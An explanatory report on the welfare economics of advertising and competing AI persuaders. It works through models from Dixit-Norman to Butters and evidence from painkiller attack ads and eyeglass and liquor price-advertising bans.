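# Competing AI Persuaders and the Welfare of the People They Target

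## Advertising economics and what AI persuaders change

An AI persuader is an AI system that chooses messages to make a person more likely to do what its deployer wants, such as buy a product or vote for a candidate. Companies, campaigns and AI developers increasingly aim such systems at the same people. Economists have argued for about a century over whether this kind of competition helps the people it targets, mostly with ordinary advertising in mind.

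Suppose a user asks a shopping app for running shoes under $100, and three shoe companies each have an AI agent in the app. One agent knows that the user runs on wet pavement and explains how well its company's soles grip. Another offers a discount that ends tonight. The third asks what was wrong with the user's previous pair and bases its pitch on the answer. The user buys one pair. Did the competition leave the user better off than a single agent would have, or than having no agent?

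Consumer surplus is what a purchase is worth to buyers minus what they pay, so a user who values shoes at $120 and buys them for $90 gains $30. Total welfare is the combined gains to users and persuaders, minus the resources and attention that persuasion uses. An externality is a harm or benefit to someone who had no part in the choice that caused it. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. In a prisoner's dilemma, when each party makes its own best move, all end up worse off than if they had all shown restraint.

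Suppose two of the shoe companies each earn $10 million a year without AI agents. An agent costs $3 million a year and takes $5 million of profit from a rival that has none. If only one company adopts an agent, it earns $12 million and its rival earns $5 million. If both adopt, neither takes profit from the other, and each earns $7 million. Adopting pays better whatever the rival does (12 against 10, or 7 against 5), so both adopt, and each ends up $3 million poorer than if neither had. The profit a company takes from its rival is an externality, which it ignores when deciding whether to adopt. These figures don't include the effect on users, who gain or lose depending on what the agents tell them.

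### Marshall's distinction and three views of advertising

The British economist Alfred Marshall distinguished useful, "constructive" advertising from wasteful, "combative" advertising. *A Theory of Combative Advertising* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2006) describes the constructive kind as drawing people's attention to opportunities to buy or sell that they may want to take, and the combative kind as repeating a firm's claims to win customers over without expanding the market. Marshall also argued that no amount of spending on advertising gives a product a permanent hold on people who can test it for themselves unless the product is fairly good for its price (reprinted in Conversable Economist, *The Case For and Against Advertising*, 2012). He made an exception for medicines that claim to treat obscure diseases.

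Later studies found a good deal of combative advertising. Bagwell's survey *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (2003) describes Jean-Jacques Lambin's 1976 study of 107 brands in eight Western European countries. Lambin found that advertising raised a brand's own sales and lowered its rivals' sales, and that rivals often responded by advertising more. He found only limited evidence that the market as a whole grew. Results from other studies vary by industry. One found that advertising enlarged the British market for cigarettes but not the one for instant coffee.

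Behind this lies the question of why anyone responds to advertising at all, and economists have given three main answers.

The informative view holds that advertising reduces the effort of finding out what is for sale and at what price. The user in the shopping app may never have heard of a new company's $80 shoe until that company's agent mentions it. Buyers who know of more sellers respond more to price, which pushes prices down and makes it easier for new firms to enter. In the 1970s Phillip Nelson extended the argument to advertisements that contain no facts. He argued that efficient firms, and firms whose customers come back, gain most from extra demand, so heavy spending on advertising suggests a good deal. Richard Schmalensee objected that if a poor product is cheap to make, its seller may gain more from each new customer than a better firm does.

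The persuasive view, dominant in the first half of the twentieth century, is that advertising changes tastes. For example, after years of hearing a famous shoe's name, a user might pay $95 for it over an $80 shoe that would serve just as well. Joan Robinson wrote in 1933 that advertising "plays upon his mind with studied skill". This loyalty makes buyers less sensitive to price and forces any newcomer to spend heavily to overcome it.

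The complementary view starts from Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, which treated tastes as stable and advertising as part of what the buyer enjoys. In *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, the economist Quiggin (2006) gives the example of shoes that make the wearer feel like a basketball star. The right customer values them more than shoes that merely cover the feet, even if the advertisement contained no information.

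Bagwell concludes from the evidence that no single view of advertising holds in every setting. This makes a general verdict hard to reach, because the three views disagree about whether the same sale made the buyer better off.

### Old wants or new wants

When a message only supplies facts, the gain is easy to define because the user's wants don't change. If the message changes those wants, the analyst has to choose whether to measure the gain by the old wants or the new ones. The famous shoe, for example, was worth $80 to the user before the advertising, but the user will now gladly pay $95 for it. Dorothea Braithwaite, writing in 1928, used the old wants. By that standard, a monopolist's taste-changing advertising can benefit buyers only if the price falls, and a small fall may not be enough.

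Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman argued that the choice of standard often does not matter. Their paper *Advertising and Welfare*, first circulated in 1976 and published in a journal in 1978, finds advertising excessive by either standard, as long as the same tastes are used to judge the situations before and after the advertising.

In an invented example, a monopolist makes shoes for $50 a pair and sells 100 pairs at $100 each. A campaign adds $20 to what buyers will pay for each pair. The seller's best response is to raise the price to $110, and sales rise to 120 pairs.[^] Profit before the cost of the campaign rises from $5,000 to $7,200, a gain of $2,200. Of that gain, $1,000 is a transfer from buyers to the seller, because it comes from charging $10 more for the 100 pairs people were already buying. The campaign creates value only through the 20 extra pairs. By the old tastes, those pairs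 are worth about $95 each on average, or $900 in total above their production cost. By the new tastes, they are worth about $115 each, or $1,300 above cost. If the campaign costs $2,000, the seller makes money on it, but total welfare falls under both standards.

For a small increase in advertising the gap between the two standards becomes negligible, and Dixit and Norman's result reduces to one line:

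change in total welfare ≈ change in profit − (quantity already sold × rise in price)

A monopolist advertises until a little more would add nothing to profit. Cutting advertising slightly from that point would barely change profit, so if advertising raises the price, the cut would raise total welfare. Competition adds to the problem in these models because each firm takes some of its extra sales from rivals, so advertising can be excessive even when it lowers prices.

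The best-known objection is that neither of Dixit and Norman's standards counts the value the campaign adds to the 100 pairs people were already buying. Their owners now value each pair $20 more, or $2,000 in total. In *Advertising and Welfare*, a published comment on the article, Fisher and McGowan (1979) argued that this gain should count because buyers may really enjoy the prestige. Counting it means judging the situation before the campaign by the old tastes and the situation after it by the new ones, which reverses the verdict on the $2,000 campaign.

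| Tastes used to judge the campaign | Value created | After the $2,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Old tastes, before and after | $900 | −$1,100 |
| New tastes, before and after | $1,300 | −$700 |
| Old tastes before, new tastes after | $3,300 | +$1,300 |

Dixit and Norman acknowledged that their method leaves this area out. Leaving it out is a mistake if the added $20 is a real gain, but not if it is only a changed opinion, and sales figures cannot show which it is.

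Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, found a more technical fault in Dixit and Norman's analysis. When they judge welfare by the new tastes, they assume that the shoes bought before the campaign already belonged to the people who would value them most after it. With more than one buyer, that is usually false. Advertising changes who buys, and the analysis misses the gain when some pairs go to people who now value them more than the previous buyers did. Dixit and Norman also assume that advertising raises prices, but Bagwell finds mixed evidence for this in markets with several firms. Where the price does not rise, the subtracted term in the formula is zero and the case against the monopolist no longer holds.

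### Advertising as something people consume

In *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, Becker and Murphy (1993) reject the choice between saying that advertising serves existing wants and saying that it creates new ones. In their model, a person's utility depends on the amount of advertising, the amount of the advertised product and everything else the person consumes. Tastes stay fixed, but more advertising makes an extra unit of the product more valuable, much as a film makes popcorn more appealing, a comparison Murphy draws in Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*. The argument is that nobody says a horror film distorts preferences, so there is no reason to say that an advertisement does.

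An advertisement can itself be a good, which people would pay to have, or a bad, which they accept only if compensated. Becker and Murphy think many television advertisements are bads that raise demand for the product even though they stir up envy or anxiety, and that the programme compensates viewers for watching them. On this account, a monopolist tends to advertise too little when advertising doesn't change the product's price, because the seller bears the whole cost and buyers keep part of the benefit.

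Quiggin accepts Becker and Murphy's test but draws the opposite conclusion. If people must be paid to watch most advertising, he argues, then most advertising is a bad. Billboards are worse because they take people's attention without compensating them. He adds that an advertisement can complement a product by making people discontented with what they already own. His argument is also relevant to AI persuaders. A user who accepts sponsored suggestions in exchange for a free assistant gets something in return, like a television viewer, while someone whose inbox fills with AI-generated pitches gets nothing, like a driver passing a billboard. Bagwell notes that the predictions of Becker and Murphy's theory often depend on assumptions about utility that nobody can observe, which limits its use as a guide to evidence.

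From here on, this report judges persuasion by total welfare and tracks consumer surplus separately, because total welfare can rise while users lose. It values users' gains by the preferences they had before the persuasion, assuming they had accurate facts, so learning of a cheaper shoe counts fully as a gain. A message that only changes preferences counts as a gain if users would willingly pay for it, as some do for prestige. Attention taken without consent counts as a loss. Votes and advice have no price, so the report judges them by how close users come to the choice they would make with accurate facts. This standard is a value judgement, and someone who instead used the preferences people have after persuasion would judge it more favourably in some of the cases that follow.

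### What AI changes

Cheaper messages can benefit users by letting them compare more offers. In a 1977 model by Gerard Butters, sellers of identical products send advertisements at random, and buyers know only the sellers they hear from. With an average of one advertisement per buyer, about 37% of buyers receive none, another 37% receive only one, and 26% receive at least two and can compare offers. With an average of three, 80% can compare. The model assumes that people read everything they receive, which seems less plausible once a language model can write a new pitch to every recipient for almost nothing. Each extra message may lead people to read fewer of the others, or to read them less carefully, a loss called attention congestion. Junk mail, telemarketing and AI-written applications are cases that can test whether this loss outweighs the benefit of having more offers to compare.

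Tailoring affects how buyers and sellers split the gains from advertising. Older advertising showed large groups the same content. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) describes systems that compose commercial content for a single exchange, using far more detail than a search history provides. A runner benefits from being matched with a better shoe, but a seller that can tailor the pitch may be able to tailor the price too. Bagwell observes that a monopolist that can do both can capture the surplus its advertising creates, which brings its advertising closer to the best level for total welfare but leaves less for the buyer. Sponsored agents inside ChatGPT are the case to watch for this combination of tailored pitches and prices.

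Unlike billboards, AI persuaders also allow two-way dialogue. A user can ask one company's agent what is wrong with another company's shoe, and the agent learns which doubts it has to overcome. Outside checking gets harder because the agent's answers vary with the wording of the question and with chance. Wu and Bao warn that regulators may struggle even to reproduce a misleading answer. The case of one user advised by several misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals differ from the user's) tests whether questioning them all is enough to protect the user.

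Whether sellers face a dilemma depends partly on how persuasive their agents are. In the example of the two shoe companies, an agent that could take only $2 million from the rival would not be worth its $3 million cost, so neither company would use one. A stronger or cheaper agent would create the dilemma, though the companies would waste less money if the agents were cheap. The experiments with opposing political chatbots measure how much AI messages persuade people and what happens when two sides send them at once.

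Finally, the user may have an AI too. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect AI shoppers to check prices and do market research, which lowers search costs and can increase competition among sellers. They also expect these AIs to make mistakes, since no one can spell out every preference in advance. Prices still reflect what people want if the mistakes are independent and each buyer is small, but they may not if the assistants all favour one marketplace or sellers learn to manipulate them.

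## Two brands fighting over a fixed market

In the earlier example, each shoe company could buy only one agent, so cheaper agents would have meant less money wasted. When companies can choose how many messages to send, they may respond to cheaper messages by sending more of them and spend as much as before.

In the standard model, two sellers compete for a prize worth V, here the profit from a fixed group of customers. Each seller's share of the customers equals its share of the messages, and each message costs c. Gordon Tullock made this kind of contest famous as a model of firms spending money to win government favours, and Corchón's *The theory of contests* applies it to two political parties that advertise for votes. Friedman (1958), who worked at M&M's Candies, described several such models for dividing an advertising budget among regions and media in *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation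 of Advertising Expenditures*.

### Cheaper messages, same spending

Suppose a seller sends x messages and its rival sends y. The seller earns

profit = V × x/(x + y) − c × x

One more message raises the seller's share by about y/(x + y)². The seller keeps adding messages until the extra share is worth only what a message costs:

V × y/(x + y)² = c

The two sellers are alike, so in equilibrium they send the same number of messages. Setting y equal to x turns the left side into V/(4x), which gives x = V/(4c). At a cost of c per message, each seller spends V/4, so together they spend half the prize. Each keeps V/4 instead of the V/2 it would have had if neither had sent any messages.

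If the prize is $100 and each message costs $1, each seller sends 25 messages and spends $25. At one cent a message, each sends 2,500 and still spends $25. Each seller serves half the customers in both cases, but customers receive 5,000 messages at the lower price instead of 50. The model does not include the attention these messages take up.

The cost of a message drops out because the sellers are in effect choosing budgets. If both pay the same price per message, each seller's share of the messages equals its share of the spending, whatever that price is.

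With n sellers, the same steps give a total spend of V(n − 1)/n. Two sellers together spend $50 of the $100, five spend $80 and ten spend $90. Each of the ten spends $9, compared with $25 when there are only two sellers, but keeps only $1.

The sellers bear all of this loss. Customers pay the same prices for the same goods, so they lose only their attention. How much of the money is wasted depends on where it goes. Spending on copywriters' time and on electricity to run a language model uses up resources. If a platform charges more for a message than it costs to deliver, the difference is a transfer from the sellers to the platform and does not reduce total welfare. Messages that tell customers something useful also offset part of their cost.

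### What the result assumes

The most important assumption is that only the ratio of messages matters, so that 50 against 25 has the same effect as 5,000 against 2,500. Corchón also describes contests in which the difference matters instead, so a ten-message lead helps as much when the rival sends thousands as when it sends none. Under that rule, cutting the cost of a message from $1 to one cent could start a fight between two sellers who had not found messages worth sending at the higher price.

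Customers may also respond less than proportionally to a lead in messages. Corchón models this by raising each seller's number of messages to a power ε, which multiplies total spending by ε (for values up to 1). If ε is 0.5, the two sellers spend $25 between them instead of $50. An AI persuader that only makes messages cheaper to write doesn't change ε, but one that makes customers respond more strongly to a lead in messages would raise ε and therefore spending.

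The sellers must also have equal costs. Suppose only one of them has an AI that cuts the cost of a message from $1 to one cent. By Corchón's formula for unequal costs, that seller sends about 98 messages, its rival sends about one, and the seller with the AI takes 99% of the customers. Each seller spends about $1, so together they spend only about $2 of the prize. But the rival earns almost nothing, so it has a strong reason to get the same AI. Once it does, each seller spends $25 again.

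Real contestants may spend more than the formula predicts. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests* cites many laboratory experiments in which participants did.

Finally, treating the market as fixed assumes that advertising neither brings in new customers nor changes the price. These are strong assumptions. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) models sellers who bid for the top position on a shopping site. Their bids add to the cost of a sale, and the equilibrium price is at least as high as it would be without advertising, so buyers may pay part of the cost of the advertising.

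### How persuasion changes the price

Advertising can change prices even when it adds nothing to the cost of each sale. Chen and colleagues show this in a model where buyers are spread along a line of length 1, with a firm at each end. A buyer's position represents their taste, so someone near the left end wants almost exactly what the left-hand firm sells, and someone in the middle likes both products equally. Buying from a firm at distance x reduces the buyer's satisfaction by t × x, in addition to the price they pay, so t measures how much a poor match matters to buyers. Production is free, and everyone buys one unit, so advertising cannot enlarge the market.

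The firms first choose how much to advertise, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each then sees the other's choice and sets a price. Buyers already know both products and both prices. Advertising only shifts their tastes towards the firm that advertises.

The price depends on how many buyers stand near the middle. Suppose both firms charge p, and one considers charging a little more, by an amount Δ. It would collect Δ more from each of its customers, who make up half the market. It would also lose the buyers within a distance Δ/(2t) of the midpoint, each worth p. If f(1/2) is the density of buyers at the midpoint, the gain and the loss balance when

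Δ/2 = p × f(1/2) × Δ/(2t)

which simplifies to

p = t / f(1/2)

Without advertising, buyers are spread evenly along the line, so the density is 1 and the price is t. If more buyers are undecided, the price is lower.

In an earlier model, Nils-Henrik von der Fehr and Kristin Stevik had assumed that equal amounts of advertising cancel out for every buyer, which leaves the price at t. Chen and colleagues instead let two equal campaigns change the spread of tastes while the average stays in the middle. When both firms advertise at level k, their formula for the density gives

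f(1/2) = 1 + (1 − 6a)k + 6bk²

Here a measures how strongly buyers respond to advertising, and b measures how quickly the response weakens as advertising increases. When both firms advertise at the maximum, k = 1, with a = 0.15 and b = 0.02, the density is 1.22 and the price falls to 0.82t. With a = 0.35 and b = 0.12, the density is 0.62 and the price rises to 1.61t.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how buyers react when they hear from both firms. Buyers who respond weakly come to see merits in both products, so their preference for either one weakens and they choose on price. Buyers who respond strongly become attached to one firm, and a discount from the other no longer tempts them. Persuasion can therefore start a price war when buyers respond weakly and soften price competition when they respond strongly.

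Firms would not necessarily advertise at the maximum. The table gives equilibrium results from Chen and colleagues' equations for a market of 1,000 buyers with t = $10. The weak response has a = 0.2 and b = 0.055, and the strong response has a = 0.3 and b = 0.1.

| Market | Advertising by each firm | Price | Total paid by buyers | Advertising bill | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advertising | 0 | $10.00 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
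| Weak response, free advertising | 0.95 | $9.04 | $9,040 | $0 | $9,040 |
| Weak response, costly advertising | 0.50 | $10.18 | $10,180 | $570 | $9,610 |
| Strong response, free advertising | 0.95 | $12.78 | $12,780 | $0 | $12,780 |

When buyers respond weakly and advertising is free, the firms lose $960 and buyers gain the same amount. Chen and colleagues describe this as an "advertising war" that leads to a "price war". The firms face a prisoner's dilemma even without advertising costs. If both stopped at an advertising level of about 0.3, the price would be $10.31, but each firm can do better for itself by advertising more.

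When buyers respond strongly to advertising, the firms gain $2,780 and buyers lose the same amount. Both firms earn more than they would without advertising, so they face no dilemma and have no reason to agree to advertise less, although their customers would benefit if they did.

Making advertising more expensive can raise profits where the response is weak. The firms advertise less, fewer buyers drift to the middle and the price recovers. In the table, the price recovery is worth more to the firms than the $570 they spend on advertising, so their combined profit rises from $9,040 to $9,610. Compared with a market without advertising, buyers pay $180 more and the firms earn $390 less, which together equal the $570 spent on advertising. Where the response is strong, Chen and colleagues find that more expensive advertising lowers profits, because it adds to the firms' costs and weakens the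 loyalty that kept prices high.

If AI only lowers the cost of weak messages, prices and profits may fall and buyers may gain. If it makes buyers respond much more strongly to messages, sellers may gain and buyers may lose. Both outcomes are possible in the model, but nobody has estimated a and b for a real market, so we don't know which is more common.

The table also leaves out the loss to buyers when advertising wins them over to a firm that suits their original tastes less well. Suppose a buyer starts at 0.3 on the line and switches to the right-hand firm. The distance to their seller grows from 0.3 to 0.7, which makes the match $4 worse by their original tastes. A lower price may or may not make up for this. We can't total these losses from the model because it gives the number of buyers at each point after advertising but not who moved where.

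### The experiment with rival commercials

Chen and colleagues also tested whether watching rival commercials can make people more undecided. They recruited 164 undergraduates at a business school on the US east coast and chose five pairs of brands: Visa and Mastercard, FedEx and UPS, Duracell and Energizer, Colgate and Aquafresh, and BMW and Audi. The students divided 100 points between the brands in each pair, watched television commercials for both, and then divided the points again. The researchers varied the order of the commercials.

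They first grouped the students by the brand each had preferred. In every category except batteries, the groups' average scores moved closer to 50, although the change for credit cards was not significant at the usual 5% level. This comparison has a known weakness, because people who give an unusually high or low score the first time tend to give a more ordinary one the second time, even if nothing has changed their minds.

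Chen and colleagues therefore ran two stricter tests. One compared how widely the scores varied before and after the commercials, and the other measured how far each student's score lay from the average. By the second measure, students moved 3.8 points closer to the average for credit cards and 3.3 points closer for cars. Both changes were significant at the 5% level in both tests. For toothpaste, students moved 2.0 points closer, but the evidence for this change is weaker (p = 0.09). Scores for courier services hardly changed. For batteries, students moved 3.2 points further from the average, so the commercials made them more partisan. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, reported that students became more undecided in four categories, but the stricter tests clearly support only two.

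To see whether such shifts could affect prices, the researchers calculated what each brand would charge if the students were its whole market. With t set to 1, BMW's price fell from 0.68 to 0.52 and Audi's from 0.48 to 0.41. Duracell's rose from 0.38 to 0.58 and Energizer's from 0.36 to 0.42. Energizer's calculated profit still fell slightly because Duracell took some of its customers.

These are calculated prices, and nobody in the experiment bought anything. The students also watched both sides' commercials in one sitting, while real buyers may see far more of one brand than the other. The results would have been more convincing with a control group that divided the points twice without watching any commercials. The experiment does show that advertising from both sides can leave people less attached to either, which was all Chen and colleagues set out to establish. They did not investigate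 why batteries were different.

### Attack advertising for painkillers

John Zhang, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that the project began with the 2000 US presidential campaign, when negative ads left him uneasy about both candidates. An attack can lower people's opinion of its target without making them like the attacker much more. Chen and colleagues' model can't represent this, because it assumes that weakening one firm's appeal always strengthens the other's.

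*Push-Me Pull-You* (Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2015) studied attacks of this kind in the US market for over-the-counter painkillers, worth about $2 billion a year. Jura Liaukonyte, a co-author, watched more than 4,000 television advertisements from 2001 to 2005 and recorded which rivals each one named. Advil spent $160 million on comparisons with Tylenol and $92 million on advertisements about itself alone. For Aleve, the figures were $132 million and $43 million. The six big brands spent $483 million on comparisons in all, about two-thirds of it aimed at Tylenol. Motrin, which belonged to the same company as Tylenol, never attacked it.

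The researchers inferred the damage from the brands' spending. They assumed that each brand advertises to maximise profit, so the last dollar it spends on any kind of advertising brings back exactly a dollar. They estimated that a dollar spent on an attack improves the attacker's image about two-thirds as much as a dollar of ordinary advertising. The other third of the return has to come from driving customers away from the target. But the attacker wins only some of those customers, since others switch to a different brand, buy a generic or stop buying painkillers. The target must therefore lose much more than the attacker gains.

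By this method, an extra dollar that Advil spent attacking Tylenol cost Tylenol $1.91 in profit, with a 90% confidence interval from $1.33 to $2.35. Bayer, which had no part in the attack, gained 9 cents. Advil only got its dollar back, so the three brands together were $1.82 worse off. An extra dollar that Tylenol spent promoting itself cost each rival between 3 and 18 cents.

The $1.82 is a loss to these sellers, but not all of it is wasted. One dollar paid for the advertisement, and some of that money presumably helped fund programmes that viewers wanted to watch. Part of the remaining 82 cents may have gone to makers of other painkillers, or to buyers if Tylenol cut its price to keep them.

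Bystanders often gained more than Bayer did. When Aleve spent a dollar attacking Tylenol, Advil gained 33 cents. An attacker ignores these gains, just as it ignores the harm to its target. So there was less attacking than would have been best for Tylenol's rivals as a group, but more than would have been best for the whole industry, because the harm to the target was larger than everyone else's gains combined.

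The exact figures are uncertain. A dollar that Tylenol spent attacking Advil cost Advil an estimated $7.47, but the confidence interval runs from $3.69 to $14.63. An earlier draft, *Push-me pull-you* (Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2012), put Tylenol's loss per dollar of Advil's attacks at about $3 instead of $1.91. All these estimates depend on the brands having chosen their spending well. If Advil attacked Tylenol out of habit, we could infer little from its budget about how much the attacks hurt Tylenol.

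Anderson and colleagues then simulated the same market without any comparative advertising. Total advertising spending fell for every brand except Excedrin, and all six brands earned more. Tylenol spent over $2 million a month less and earned nearly $2 million more. Advil saved almost as much on advertising, but its profit rose by at most about a quarter of that saving. Advil and Aleve responded by promoting themselves more. The gains are smaller than the damage from a single attack might suggest because each brand's image recovers along with its rivals' images.

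Prices and sales barely changed in the simulation. This resembles the simple contest, in which sellers spend money to fight over customers and buyers pay about the same as before. It suggests that the brands' losses were mostly advertising costs and that little of the money went to buyers through lower prices.

However, the simulation doesn't count the value of what viewers learned. The US Federal Trade Commission encourages comparative advertising that is truthful and backed by evidence, because it can help people choose. A true statement that one painkiller needs fewer pills a day than another could be very useful to someone in pain, even if it reduced the other brand's sales. Anderson and colleagues say that future work should account for the value of this information. If many of the advertisements contained such facts, the simulation overstates how much of the spending was wasted.

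## Price advertising by opticians

If buyers learn useful facts from advertising, banning it should raise the prices they pay. US states once differed enough in how they regulated eyeglass advertising to allow a test of this. In 1963 about three-quarters of them restricted it in some way. Florida treated price advertising as unprofessional conduct, for which an optometrist could lose the right to practise. Arkansas banned advertising in almost every medium, including shop windows, handbills and display advertisements in the telephone directory. Texas had no restrictions.

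Benham (1972), in *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses*, asked several professors at the University of Chicago what a ban on advertising would do to eyeglass prices. All the marketing professors and about 40% of the economists expected prices to stay the same or fall. A ban would save sellers the cost of advertising, which at one large chain was about $2 for every pair sold.

Benham then looked at what people had paid, using a national survey of medical spending in 1963. The table compares states that banned all eyeglass advertising with states that allowed it freely. The number of buyers is in brackets.

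| Average price paid | All advertising banned | No restrictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, all states in the comparison | $33.04 (50) | $26.34 (127) | $6.70 |
| Glasses, North Carolina against Texas and Washington, DC | $37.48 (21) | $17.98 (27) | $19.50 |
| Glasses and eye examination, all states in the comparison | $40.96 (121) | $37.10 (261) | $3.86 |

Adjusting for buyers' income, age, sex and family size raised the first difference to $7.48. Buyers in states that banned only price advertising paid just $1.32 more than those in states with no restrictions, which suggests that even advertisements without prices helped lower prices. But this estimate depends heavily on buyers in New York. When they are excluded, bans on price advertising alone appear to raise prices about as much as complete bans.

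Advertisements without prices could still lower prices by bringing in cheaper sellers. A high-volume, low-price shop has to draw customers from a wide area, so those customers need to know it exists. Several chains told Benham they would not enter a market where they couldn't advertise. Commercial firms and clinics served 36% of buyers in the states that allowed advertising and 15% in the states that banned it.

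The main weakness of the comparison is that states with bans may have differed in other ways. North Carolina had other laws that tended to raise prices, so the $19.50 gap probably overstates the effect of its ban. Benham found that adjusting for the number of opticians and optometrists per head barely changed the main estimate, but had no good measure of the other laws. A few expensive purchases also widened the gap, since the difference between median prices was only $4.

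The survey did not record the quality of the glasses either. As a check, Benham priced the same specification of lens and frame at 19 shops in 1971. The average was $25.90 in Texas and $31.70 in New Mexico, which restricted advertising. John Kwoka later measured quality by the length of eye examinations. In states that allowed advertising, firms that advertised gave shorter examinations and those that did not gave longer ones. Average quality seemed higher than under a ban.

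The study greatly influenced policy. According to *I Can See Clearly Now*, by Kobayashi and Muris, the US Supreme Court cited the study in 1977 when it allowed a legal clinic to advertise.

### Liquor prices in Rhode Island

Benham suggested that following prices through a change in the law would be a better test. *The Effect of Price Advertising on Prices* (Milyo and Waldfogel, 1999) did this for liquor in Rhode Island, which had banned advertising of liquor prices since 1956, even in store windows. The Supreme Court struck down the ban on 13 May 1996. Milyo and Waldfogel had started collecting prices in June 1995, after learning that the court would hear the case. They gathered 6,480 prices for 33 products at 115 stores in Rhode Island and in Massachusetts, where price advertising was legal throughout. Many store managers objected to having their prices recorded, so the researchers sometimes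 had to memorise about ten prices per visit.

Rhode Island's prices fell by between 0.4% and 0.8% relative to Massachusetts's after the ruling, too little to distinguish from no change. Stores did sell the products they advertised in the newspaper for over 20% less, though this figure comes from only 22 prices. Their other products did not get cheaper. Stores that did not advertise kept their prices up even when a rival advertised the same bottle, although the owner of one small store had said before the ruling that he would match a large neighbour's price cuts.

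Customers can pay less without any store cutting its prices, if they move to cheaper stores. Under the ban, the stores that later advertised in the newspaper were already 7.7% cheaper than non-advertisers. Milyo and Waldfogel had no figures for liquor sales, so they used sales of lottery tickets, which nearly all of Rhode Island's liquor stores sell. Nine newspaper advertisers raised their share of the sample's ticket sales from 16.4% in 1995 to 18.4% in mid-1997. If liquor sales shifted similarly, 2% of trade moved to stores about 8% cheaper, which lowers the average price paid by less than 0.2%. The advertised bargains would lower it further.

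Part of the contrast with eyeglasses may come from another Rhode Island law, which barred anyone from owning more than one liquor store, so chains could not enter the market as they had in the optical trade. The study also covers only about a year after the ruling, which may be too short for expensive small stores to close. The gap Benham found may also have come partly from the other restrictions. The Rhode Island study is better evidence on how existing shops respond at first, but it doesn't show what happens when advertising lets a new kind of seller enter.

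### How wider reach lowers the mark-up

Grossman and Shapiro (1984), in *Informative Advertising with Differentiated Products*, modelled sellers whose accurate advertising is buyers' only source of information. Brekke and Kuhn (2009), in *On the Competitive Effect of Informative Advertising*, analysed a two-firm version. It uses the same line of buyers and the same match cost t as Chen and colleagues' model of persuasion, but messages do not change buyers' tastes. A buyer learns a firm's product and price only if the firm's message reaches them.

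Each firm pays aφ²/2 to reach a share φ of buyers, chosen at random, so each additional buyer costs more to reach than the last. If both firms reach the same share, a fraction φ² of buyers know both firms and can compare them. Another fraction, 2φ(1 − φ), know only one firm and, by assumption, buy from it.

Let m be the mark-up, the price minus the cost of production. Each firm has φ(1 − φ/2) customers. If it raises its price by a small amount Δ, it collects Δ more from each of them but loses φ²Δ/(2t) buyers who know both firms and stand near the middle. The gain and the loss balance when

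m = t(2 − φ)/φ

The firm also has to decide how many people to reach. One more buyer purchases with probability 1 − φ/2, because half of those who also know the rival prefer it. Reaching slightly more buyers costs aφ per buyer, so the firm stops when

m(1 − φ/2) = aφ

Solving the two equations together gives

m = √(2at) and φ = 2/(1 + √(2a/t))

These formulas hold when a is at least t/2. At that cost, both firms already reach everyone.

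In the table, t = 1 and the cost of advertising falls from a = 2 to a = 0.5. Buyers' gains are calculated on the assumption that a perfectly matched product is worth 4 more than it costs to make. The last four rows are totals for a market with one unit of buyers.

| | a = 2 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark-up | 2 | 1 |
| Share of buyers each firm reaches | 67% | 100% |
| Buyers who know both firms | 44% | 100% |
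| Buyers who know neither | 11% | 0% |
| Each firm's advertising spending | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Each firm's profit after advertising | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Consumer surplus | 1.44 | 2.75 |
| Total welfare | 2.33 | 3.25 |

Buyers gain more than the firms lose. Cheaper messages left total spending unchanged in the contest over a fixed market, but here they reduce it, because more buyers can compare and the mark-up that the firms are competing for shrinks. Both firms would be better off if advertising were expensive, which may help explain why established opticians supported the bans. An optometrist in Washington, DC, which had no restrictions, told Benham that restrictions would be the first item on the agenda if optometrists ever gained control.

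The result depends on the assumption that people who know only one firm will buy at its price. Brekke and Kuhn show that it reverses if some of them would rather go without. A price rise of Δ then drives away buyers over a distance of Δ/t among those who know only one firm, but Δ/(2t) among those who know both. Buyers who know only one firm are therefore more sensitive to price, and telling them about the other lets firms charge more. For example, if t = 1 and the product is worth 1.5 more than it costs to make, the mark-up is 0.80 when each firm reaches half the buyers and 1 when both reach everyone.

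Eyeglasses probably fit the original assumption better. People in Benham's high-price states spent more per head on glasses and examinations, so high prices don't seem to have made many of them go without.

### Too much or too little information

Lower prices alone don't show that firms send the right number of advertisements. The usual benchmark for that number is the model described earlier from *Equilibrium Distributions of Sales and Advertising Prices* (Butters, 1977), in which firms send advertisements for identical products at random.

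Suppose a product costs $50 to make and is worth $100 to every buyer, and a message costs $5. A seller asking $100 makes a sale only if the buyer has heard from nobody else, and then keeps the whole $50 gain, so the message benefits the seller as much as it benefits society. Sellers asking less make sales more often, but competition leaves all sellers with zero expected profit. Sellers keep sending messages until only 10% of buyers have heard from nobody, because a 10% chance of $50 just covers the $5. Beyond that point, another message would also cost society more than it is worth.

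If messages cost 50 cents instead, only 1% of buyers get no messages. The average buyer gets 4.6 messages instead of 2.3, but advertising spending per buyer falls from $11.51 to $2.30. Since sellers break even, buyers get the whole benefit, and their average gain rises from $33.49 to $47.20.

Differences between products upset this balance. In the two-firm example with a = 2, a newly reached buyer has a one-in-three chance of not knowing the rival. If the buyer doesn't know the rival, the message creates 3.5 of value on average, after allowing for a poor match, but the firm collects only its mark-up of 2, so it has too little reason to advertise. If the buyer does know the rival, the message creates 0.25 of value on average, through a better match. The buyer switches half the time, so the firm collects 1 on average and has too much reason to advertise.

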